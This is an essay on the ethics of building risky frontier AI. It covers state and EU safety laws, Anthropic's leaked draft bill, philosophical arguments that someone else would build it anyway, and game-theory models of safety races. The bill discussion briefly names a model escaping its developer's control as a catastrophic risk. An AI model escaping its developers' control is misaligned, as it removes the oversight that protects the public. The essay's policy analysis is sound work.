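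AI developers are in a different position from the scientists at Asilomar, few of whom had a product to launch in 1975, when the first biotechnology companies were only just starting. The largest AI developers get their money from customers and investors, so no research agency can make them stop by withholding a grant. The biologists could also agree to use sealed laboratories and a weakened strain of bacteria, which were precautions that people could inspect. If AI researchers don't know how to contain their newest models, as Mills's sources fear, they have no equivalent precaution to agree on.

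Even Asilomar had serious gaps. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union later used the new genetic methods in its secret weapons programme. The agreement restrained people who wanted their colleagues' respect or needed American grants.

### What the statutes require

Legislators have mostly made rules for companies rather than individual researchers. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging consensus in international approaches and several American states that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

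- **The European Union.** Since August 2025 the AI Act has had rules for general-purpose models. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
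- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* adds that they must share internal risk assessments with the state in confidence. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million.
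- **Illinois.** CSIS groups SB 315 with the California and New York measures because it has the same core priorities. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim writes that people are already discussing how states could go further, with accredited auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations.

Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. It is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to plan no safety work or disclose none of it, but the company still decides most of what the plan contains. A developer could be fined if its framework promises eight weeks of testing and it gives testers only one week, but it would be within the law if it had promised only one. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little,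 although the public could at least read a very weak framework.

None of these laws requires a researcher to refuse a task or to pay the fine if her company breaks the rules. State law protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require them to report. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, proposing a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

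### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill's most disputed part, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that might cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

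The 50-person threshold limits when the government may stop a model in advance. It doesn't make deaths below that number lawful, so a writer for Zeteo, a left-leaning news outlet, misread it in concluding that Anthropic thinks a model "should be permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people". The victims' families could still sue. Anthropic wrote in its framework that complying should give a company no immunity from liability, and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft preserved the states' common law on liability.

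The numbers come from California, as Anthropic can also point out, but California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit the government's power to intervene. Requiring companies to write special plans only for very large disasters is reasonable, but it is much harder to explain why a court shouldn't be able to stop a model that will probably kill 40 people.

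The threshold also applies to the size of a disaster separately from its probability. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing 40 deaths and another has a 5% chance of causing 200. The first would kill 36 people on average and the second 10. Yet only the second could qualify for a court order under the draft, if a judge accepted a 5% chance as a foreseeable and imminent risk.

The word "imminent" may be the greater obstacle in practice, because a test can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon but not that anybody is about to try. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed, including the attack on Hugging Face, caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Many people would still regard that attack as a good reason to step in.

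Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in the summer. Like the draft, the bill requires imminence. CFO Dive reported that it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". But the department could act without first winning in court. The bill's reporting rule is broader too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm. Anthropic's framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

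Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill arguably makes it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. The government already had some power to intervene. CNA reports that in June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would bar every other federal agency from forcing such a suspension. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had asked for a broader power to block dangerous models than either current law or the proposals then in Congress provided.

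That suspension also helps explain the case for a weaker power. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock allowed that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the emergency powers, because a president could easily abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has grounds for this fear, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, but it also has an obvious interest in being hard to shut down. Requiring the government to go before a judge would be enough to address the fear, without also requiring a minimum number of deaths.

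Bullock found a different weakness in the rules for evaluators, who could register without a licence and be paid by the company they were checking. He expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Bullock is right, the threshold may matter less than it seems, because the Commerce Department would seldom hear about a dangerous model in time.

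Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that would override state laws. Cimino defended the rest as a translation of the company's June proposals that left out some of what Anthropic would like to see passed. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Congress treats a draft bill as a company's request, so a modest bill sets a low starting point for any compromise.

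On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline. It would let the government block even the training of a model whose abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, and would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Trahan was also changing her bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump has opposed strict regulation, so nobody knows which of these proposals will become law.

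### Is it enough to obey the law?

A developer that follows every rule has a respectable defence. Elected legislators, not executives, are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. If each company follows its own conscience instead, safety standards will differ between companies, and the most careful company may lose business to the least careful. The law at least sets public standards that apply to all of them.

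This is the division of moral labour again, with legislators in place of an expert agency, and it works only if the legislators do their part. Amodei doubts that they can keep up. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with legislation, which "moves very slowly". SB 53 took effect more than a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, and developers released several generations of models in the meantime. An executive who knows about a danger that no legislator has heard of can't assume that the legislature has considered and accepted it.

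American courts don't usually treat following the rules as enough either. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts also generally read safety statutes as setting a minimum, so a developer could do everything SB 53 requires and still be negligent.

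But lawsuits are a poor substitute for timely rules. They come after the harm, the victims have to prove what caused it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Trahan argued in the summer that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He wants legislation partly because voluntary promises fail if a single company breaks them.

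Companies also help write the rules. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated a bill that would have limited the government's power over Anthropic's models. A developer that persuades legislators to leave a precaution out of a law can't later cite the omission as evidence that society didn't want the precaution.

A developer that thinks better laws are needed has to decide how far to follow them before they exist. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes steps that Anthropic has taken before any law required them, and InfoCom lists several. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

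It isn't hypocritical to support a strict rule for everyone while doing less alone, if the rule only works when everyone follows it. A citizen can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But a waiting period is useful whatever a company's rivals do, because it gives the company time to find out whether its own model is dangerous before that model helps build the next one. If Amodei believes that finding out takes at least 60 days, Anthropic should explain why it plans to wait only 14.

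## Is building a dangerous system excused if someone else would build it anyway?

A developer may admit that its system is dangerous but argue that refusing to build it would achieve nothing, because another company would build it instead, perhaps with less care. Arms exporters make the same argument. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister in 2002, as saying that if Britain stopped its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

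Written out in full, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If I don't do this dangerous work, somebody else will.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if I had done it.
3. So my doing the work doesn't make things worse.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse.
5. So it isn't wrong for me to do the work.

If the other person would do much more harm than I would, I may even have a duty to do the work so that he doesn't.

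Whether somebody else would do the work, and how badly, is a factual question, separate from the moral question of whether an act can be wrong without making things worse. Suppose several young men come across an old man on his own, and one of them is determined to rob him. If another robs him first, the robber can truthfully say that the old man would have lost his wallet anyway. Butterflies and Wheels calls it absurd to consider this robber blameless, and most people would agree. But the essay is wrong to claim that someone who judges acts purely by their consequences has to condemn him because the robbery had a bad result. Such a person compares the result with what would have happened otherwise, and here the two are the same.

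### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers usually discuss this excuse through a story that Bernard Williams published in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a family to support and few prospects of work. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a good job. George objects to such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who would pursue the research zealously.

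If only the consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, since doing so would support his family and slow the weapons' development. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons. In Williams's view, a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is, and George would lose his integrity by acting against his own because of what another chemist would otherwise do.

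Williams thought that other considerations sometimes outweigh integrity. In another of his stories, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams thought that Jim probably should, and objected only that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, find the decision too easy.

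### Beans, votes and onions

Jonathan Glover had more sympathy with the utilitarians. His 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as Glover, 2003) begins with a scientist who defends his work on chemical weapons by saying that somebody else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that this would excuse almost anything, because there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or to guard a gas chamber.

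He first deals with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers still lose all their beans, but nobody notices the loss of any single bean. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the English text, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

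Either way, the villagers have no lunch and each bandit has eaten a hundred beans. Glover concludes that when many small contributions add up to a harm, we should count each one as a fraction of that harm. So an AI researcher who makes a dangerous model very slightly more dangerous can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

Elections work differently, because a candidate who wins by one vote has won completely. If a voter knew how everyone else would vote, he would know whether his own vote could change the result, and usually it couldn't. When he doesn't know, he has more reason to vote, because his vote might decide the result.

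Neither example rebuts the excuse of a scientist whose job would certainly go to somebody else. We could ask him what would happen if every scientist did the same, but Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, doubts that this helps. To be fair, the question would have to describe his situation fully and ask what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. The answer is again that it would make no difference.

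Glover thinks a better reply is to point to the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do something useful elsewhere, while the person who would replace him might not. His colleagues may think better of weapons research if he joins it and slightly worse of it if he refuses on principle, whereas an applicant who was turned down would probably just complain about the job market. Refusing would also make it easier for him to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

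These effects can grow, as when people sell a falling currency and make it fall further. Glover calls such processes spirals, and one refusal can contribute to a spiral if it makes the next person more willing to refuse. But he admits that side effects won't always count against taking the job. This scientist may influence nobody, and he may have a large family and no other offer. According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover thinks an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, but many acts that seem to make no difference actually make one.

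Glover criticizes people who protect their integrity when others suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel holds out the onion to pull her out. When other sinners grab it too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover would admire a Jim who couldn't bring himself to kill, even though this scruple had too much power over him. But a Jim who refused because he had read Williams and wanted to keep his integrity, when killing one person would have saved nineteen, would be like the old woman.

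This argument is more convincing about Jim than about George. If Jim refuses, twenty people in front of him will die. George has only somebody's word that the other chemist would work harder, and perhaps no army will ever use the weapons.

### Counting only the difference you make

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people choosing a job should consider who would do it if they didn't. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so her taking it would save only one more life a week. She might do more good in a highly paid job if she gave most of the money away.

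The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose the highly paid job is at a petrochemical company whose emissions contribute to climate change. If Sophie refuses it, another engineer, who probably cares less about emissions, will do the work. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, so if total emissions are no higher with Sophie in the job, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

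MacAskill limits this argument. It applies only if Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would. If she harms different people than her replacement would, as a trader might when her speculation disrupts the price of wheat, the harm has to be an unintended side effect. If she also does as much harm as her replacement would, her donations have to do far more good than the harm she causes, because it isn't right to cause a hundred deaths to save a hundred and one people. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men and child traffickers, even though somebody else would do those jobs too. He also asks only which career is best for someone who wants to help others, and leaves open what she is obliged to do.

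A researcher who works on dangerous AI and keeps her salary can't use the part of the argument about donations. She has to rely on doing less harm than her replacement, which may be hard because employers try to hire the person who will do the job best. Being good at making models more powerful may bring a dangerous model sooner, while being good at finding their faults makes them safer. Replaceability is therefore a much better reason for taking a job in safety research than for taking one that makes models more capable.

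MacAskill's example of someone who did good inside a terrible system is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He also did good by deliberately running the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George could likewise delay the weapons by working slowly. But Glover points out that George would have to deceive his employer constantly, and a person who lies all day at work may find it hard to be honest elsewhere.

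MacAskill replies to Williams that many people have no deep commitment against the job in question, and that some who do have misunderstood their own values. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies because they damage the environment might serve the environment best by working for one and giving away her pay. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. This example shows that people can do work they dislike without giving up their integrity. It is less helpful to George, because he objects to making weapons and the job would require him to make them.

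MacAskill also sees a serious risk that Sophie's colleagues will change her. After ten years among people who keep their money, she may decide to keep hers. He suggests that she announce her plans publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An AI researcher who joins a company to make it more careful could do the same by telling her friends which company decisions would make her leave.

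### When the next person in line is worse

The philosopher Scott Wisor calls George's predicament the "moral problem of worse actors". It arises when all of these are true:

- Someone of at least average decency is considering an act that would ordinarily be wrong.
- A less decent person intends to do it if she doesn't.
- The consequences would then be much worse.
- She can easily and reliably foresee this.
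- Only one of them can do it at a time.

Companies face the problem too. Around 2000, the Canadian firm Talisman Oil owned part of an oil venture in Sudan that helped fund a government fighting a brutal civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its share to an Indian state company. The government still got its oil money, and the new owner was harder for campaigners to influence and less likely to improve conditions for workers and local people.

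Wisor sets aside several similar cases. In one, the next person would do the same harm or slightly less, and so is no worse an actor. In another, the harms add up, as when each extra arms dealer in a war zone puts more guns into people's hands. In a third, any one of many actors could cause the whole harm, as when hundreds of companies are considering dumping waste in a river and one load is enough to spoil it. In the last two cases, doing the harmful thing yourself doesn't stop anyone else from doing it.

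He thinks neither of the simplest answers works. One is that George must never make weapons, whatever anybody else would do. But if his refusal will foreseeably lead to a new weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, it is hard to accept a moral theory that gives those deaths no weight. The other is that George should do whatever has the best result. Suppose an officer is ordered to massacre a thousand innocent villagers, and if he refuses, his deputy will kill the same thousand people and also break somebody's finger. This answer implies that the officer must lead the massacre to save the finger, which is absurd.

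Wisor therefore gives some weight to both considerations. He holds that doing the bad thing can be permissible, and sometimes obligatory, when the next person would do much more harm. The very worst acts may become permissible but never obligatory. Even when the act is permissible, it remains objectionable, so the person who does it has further duties.

One is to keep her integrity, which Wisor understands as being faithful to all her important commitments, including the ones she is acting against. George can keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly and for his family's sake. But if he then accepts promotion after promotion and moves to an even worse weapons company, it is hard to believe that he still minds the work. The excuse that someone worse would do the job is less credible when a person relies on it throughout her career than when she uses it once or twice.

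She also has what Wisor calls expressive responsibility, a duty to say openly that the act is bad. Saying so lets other people hold her to that standard. If George tells his friends that nobody should be making these weapons, they can ask him two years later what he has done about it. An AI developer that thinks it would be better if nobody built its next model should say so to its customers and investors, not just to its own staff.

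A developer's regulatory responsibility begins with her own conduct. An officer who leads a misguided raid because a reckless colleague would otherwise lead it must keep deaths as low as he can and make sure his soldiers do the same. He should also work for rules that would make such choices rarer. If the law banned chemical weapons research, George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, wouldn't have to worry about who would replace him.

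Finally, she has to accept a considerable share of the cost of compensating the victims, even though they might have suffered more under somebody else. George might owe part of his salary to charities that help survivors of war. Wisor thinks a company that leaves knowing a worse one will take over may also owe something, though less, to the people it leaves behind. Companies that were never involved don't owe those people compensation for staying away.

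These duties undermine one common use of the excuse. A developer that says a worse company would otherwise take its place is claiming to be more careful than that company, so it can't use the same argument to justify being less careful.

### Do AI developers replace each other?

Wisor's last condition is the hardest for AI companies to meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build advanced models at the same time, and none has to wait for another to leave the field. A new developer usually adds a dangerous system to the ones that already exist.

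Suppose a careless developer's system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful company is thinking of building one with a 2% chance. If it stays out, the risk is 3%. If it builds and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.94%.

This case is more like the arms dealers' than George's. The careful company might still reduce the total risk if it made its rival safer, perhaps by sharing its safety research or winning over its rival's customers. But to offset the risk from its own system, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 3% to about 1%, not just be safer than the rival.

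The comparison with the river is also imperfect. One more load of poison makes little difference if somebody else is certain to poison the river, but nobody knows that a rival's AI system will cause a catastrophe, so each additional developer can still raise the chance of one.

Developers may also fail the condition about foresight. Two companies can each believe that the other is more dangerous, and at least one of them must be wrong. Neither can inspect the other's unreleased models, and each has a strong financial interest in believing that the world is safer with it in the lead.

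An individual researcher meets the last condition more easily, because only one person can fill a particular post. But a company that is short of good researchers may hire every suitable applicant, so if one of them refuses, it will have one researcher fewer. Wisor makes a related point about George. If he is one of only five people who could do the job, he might persuade the other four to refuse as well, but he probably couldn't persuade dozens. The more unusual a researcher's skills are, the less she can claim that somebody else would do the same work.

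### What if replacement is only likely?

Even when there is only one post, it may stay empty if a researcher turns it down. Suppose her work in the job would create a 2% risk of a serious accident, and the next candidate, who is less careful, would create a 3% risk. If the company is certain to hire him when she refuses, she lowers the risk by one percentage point by accepting.

Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that the company will find a replacement, and an empty post adds no risk. If she refuses, there is a 60% chance of a 3% risk, which comes to 1.8%. This is lower than 2%, so refusing is safer. If *p* is the chance of replacement, taking the job is safer only when

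3*p* > 2,

so the chance of replacement has to be more than two in three.

The answer depends heavily on how much more careful she is than the other candidate. If the other candidate would create a risk of 2.2% instead of 3%, she would have to be about 91% sure that the company would replace her. Someone who wants the job can easily overestimate the difference between herself and a stranger, and a small mistake can reverse the answer.

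An empty post can also be dangerous. Suppose that part of the job is to catch other people's mistakes, and that leaving it empty would create a 1% risk. Refusing then gives a 60% chance of a 3% risk and a 40% chance of a 1% risk, or 2.2% overall, so she should take the job. The break-even chance of replacement falls from two in three to one in two. This is another reason why the argument suits safety researchers better than their colleagues. (Some people with serious doubts about the industry do join it, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published his reasons for going to Anthropic.)

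Wisor treats uncertainty in much the same way. He thinks that the less likely a worse actor is to appear, the less weight we should give him, but that we shouldn't ignore him. Suppose a country gives military aid to a brutal government, and there is a 40% chance that if it stopped, another country would take over the aid and let promising peace talks collapse. The current donor should consider that risk before stopping, because the war might then go on for decades.

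These calculations cover only the risk of an accident. They leave out whether the researcher wants to be someone who does this work, and what her refusal might lead others to do.

They also leave out a third option, which is to take the job and run all the safety tests. Suppose the researcher takes the job, and her manager asks her to drop some tests to meet a launch date, which would raise her risk from 2% to 2.5%. She would still be safer than the person who would have had her job. That comparison helps her decide whether to accept the job, but it doesn't justify dropping tests she could run. If she would lose the job for insisting on the tests, she has to make the comparison again with 2.5% as her own risk. Staying is then safer than leaving only if the chance of replacement is more than 83%.

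A developer can apply the same reasoning to its own releases. Its existence may be better than a careless rival taking all its customers, but skipping a particular test may still be wrong. To justify skipping the test, the developer would have to argue separately that running it would delay the developer so long that the rival would win, which is a claim about race pressure.

### Who follows when someone refuses?

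Defenders of Britain's slave trade argued that if Britain gave it up, other nations would take over its share. Wisor recalls that William Pitt, the prime minister, called this prediction false, because the French were busy with a rebellion in their colony of Saint-Domingue and other countries lacked the money to expand. Pitt also asked how such an evil could ever end if each nation waited for all the others to agree.

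In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2019) discusses research that could help people do harm. He argues that no breakthrough is inevitable, so a researcher can justifiably say only that others might make it "with a certain likelihood". He adds that moral behaviour is contagious, so a researcher who abstains sets an example, while one who says that others will do it anyway encourages everyone to stop feeling accountable.

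Hagendorff's evidence for contagion includes studies of how solar panels spread and of how people might shift to more sustainable diets. Scientists plausibly influence each other too, but someone who installs solar panels because a neighbour did may save money, while a researcher who gives up a famous discovery because a colleague did gets no such benefit. Hagendorff also concedes that if one institute withholds a dangerous result, another may find and publish it, and that in many cases this is only a matter of time. His paper describes DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its makers stopped selling it soon after its release, but people could still use it on other websites.

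But DeepNude had already been on sale, so its makers were trying to take back something that people had copied. A model that nobody outside the company has is easier to hold back. Even if somebody else builds a similar one a year later, the public has had a year to prepare. Anyone who commits what Koepsell called the "eventual" fallacy ignores this extra time.

People can also be replaceable individually but not as a group. Kagan (2011) describes cases where the result is bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Suppose a hundred researchers could work on a dangerous project that needs sixty. The first forty to refuse don't stop it, and each can truthfully say that the company found somebody else. The project stops when the forty-first refuses. Since nobody knows how many others will refuse, each researcher is in the position of Glover's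 voter before a close election. If people refuse quietly, the forty-first may never realise how close the project is to stopping, so researchers have a reason to refuse in public.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on general-purpose AI models, considers the reply that someone else will build a model and "may likely do it worse". Like Williams, it answers that people have reasons not to build something they can't endorse, and that it matters who builds the bad model. It also predicts that if one company builds the best possible version of an ethically dubious model, it will make it easier for others to try something similar and put those that hold back at a disadvantage.

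If this is right, a company can help make its own prediction come true. It builds a model because it expects a rival to build one, and the rival, which had been undecided, now feels that it has to. In the earlier example, the careful company assumed that its rival's 3% risk would exist whatever it did. Suppose instead that the rival had only a 50% chance of going ahead, and that the careful company's decision to build made it certain to. That decision would raise the total risk from 1.5% to 4.94%. The careful company might later say that the rival was always going to build the model, and nobody could prove otherwise.

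The same report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, uses its own replaceability argument when it discusses whether to publish models. It gives little weight to the harm that governments and other well-resourced groups might do with a published model, because they could probably build a similar one themselves. It counts mainly the harm from people who could use a published model but couldn't make one, such as spammers, and concludes that the benefits of publishing are greater. This is a reasonable way to work out what publication adds if the predictions are right, but they can go out of date. An estimate that was fair for the models of 2021, when people worried mostly about spam and fake reviews, isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

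The report treats when not to build as a question for the whole profession as well as for individuals. A developer that fears worse rivals has a particular reason to want strict laws, because they would bind the rivals too. Anthropic's draft bill would have left the government with little power to stop either Anthropic or a more careless company. A developer that lobbies for weak rules is partly responsible if a worse actor is later free to take its place.

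## Does competition justify spending less time on safety?

A developer may want to test its model for two more weeks but fear losing its lead because it expects a rival to release a similar model in ten days. If every developer reasons this way, they can all skip tests that each would have preferred to run.

### How a race wears precaution down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

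A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' abilities vary at random between 0 and *µ*. If *µ* is large, ability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by doing less safety work.

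Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anybody's ability, including its own, each chooses

s = µ / (en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, *µ* at 1.5 and enmity at 1, both choose a safety level of 0.75, so there is a 25% chance of a disaster. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by another 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 0.75 to it, because its AI works three times in four, so it gains about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. If it cut any further, it would lose more than it gained.

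The teams gain nothing by taking the risk. Both have cut safety by the same amount, so each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution.

The result changes if each team knows its own ability, or if everybody knows everybody's. With *µ* still at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
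|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity always makes a disaster less likely, and more teams usually make it more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

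More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability. When everybody knows every team's ability, the best team wins, and it takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the second team is close behind, the leader takes almost none. AI developers now publish their AI systems' scores on the day of release, so each has a fair idea of how close its rivals are. This isn't a reason to hide safety tests, because the dangerous information in the model is about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

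The model assumes that one team wins once and for all. This poorly describes a race to sell a slightly better chatbot, where a company that finishes two weeks late loses some customers but can compete again with its next release. The assumption fits better if the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Enmity is also partly up to the people in the race. In the version where nobody knows any team's abilities, two teams with *µ* at 1.5 take every precaution when their enmity is 0.75 or lower. An executive who hates to see a competitor succeed is therefore responsible for some of the pressure she faces.

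### Two games with different duties

Two simpler games show what a developer can do about the pressure. In each, two developers decide separately whether to test or skip testing. Each number is one developer's payoff, and higher is better for that developer.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** you test | 3 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** you skip | 4 | 1 |
| **Assurance game:** you test | 4 | 0 |
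| **Assurance game:** you skip | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by skipping safety tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the developer scores 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer scores 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Both developers therefore skip and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had tested.

In the assurance game, you do better by testing if the rival tests and by skipping if it skips. Suppose you think the rival will test with probability *p*. Testing gives you 4*p* on average, and skipping gives you 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so testing is better when *p* is more than a half. Two developers who want to test can still both skip because each suspects the other will skip.

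A promise does little in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. The developers need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law that fines any developer that skips safety work. A fine of 2 would be enough, since a developer that skipped alone would then get 2 instead of 4, and if both skipped, each would get −1. A developer in this position ought to support such a law, even when it is in the lead.

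Playing repeatedly can also help. Suppose your rival tests until it catches you skipping, then always skips. If the chance of another round is always more than one in three, you do better in the long run by testing. But this works only if the rival can find out that you skipped and nobody causes a disaster that ends the game.

In the assurance game, information can be enough to get developers to test. A developer can publish its test plan before the launch, let outsiders check that it followed the plan, and promise to keep testing as long as its rivals do. These steps are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, and the rivals want to be convinced. So the developer owes its rivals both a willingness to test if they do and evidence of that willingness. If it keeps its plans secret, it can't fairly use their suspicion as an excuse for skipping tests.

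Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on what their executives care about. An executive who cares only about sales may see a prisoner's dilemma where a colleague who fears a catastrophe sees an assurance game. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, suggests that many people inside the companies see an assurance game. Its signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

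The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players may have different interests. In one outcome, called Trust, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will exploit it, much as in the assurance game. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up. Reassurance alone wouldn't help, because the player behind doesn't want to pause. According to the column, Subversion ends when that player comes to fear a catastrophe more.

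### What the race can excuse

A race can explain why a developer skipped a test without justifying it. Suppose two haulage firms drive through the same village, and each tells its drivers to speed because the other does. Neither can slow down alone without losing contracts, so the firms are in equilibrium, but this only describes what is best for each firm given what the other does. The villagers never agreed to the race, and their children's lives matter more than the firms' contracts.

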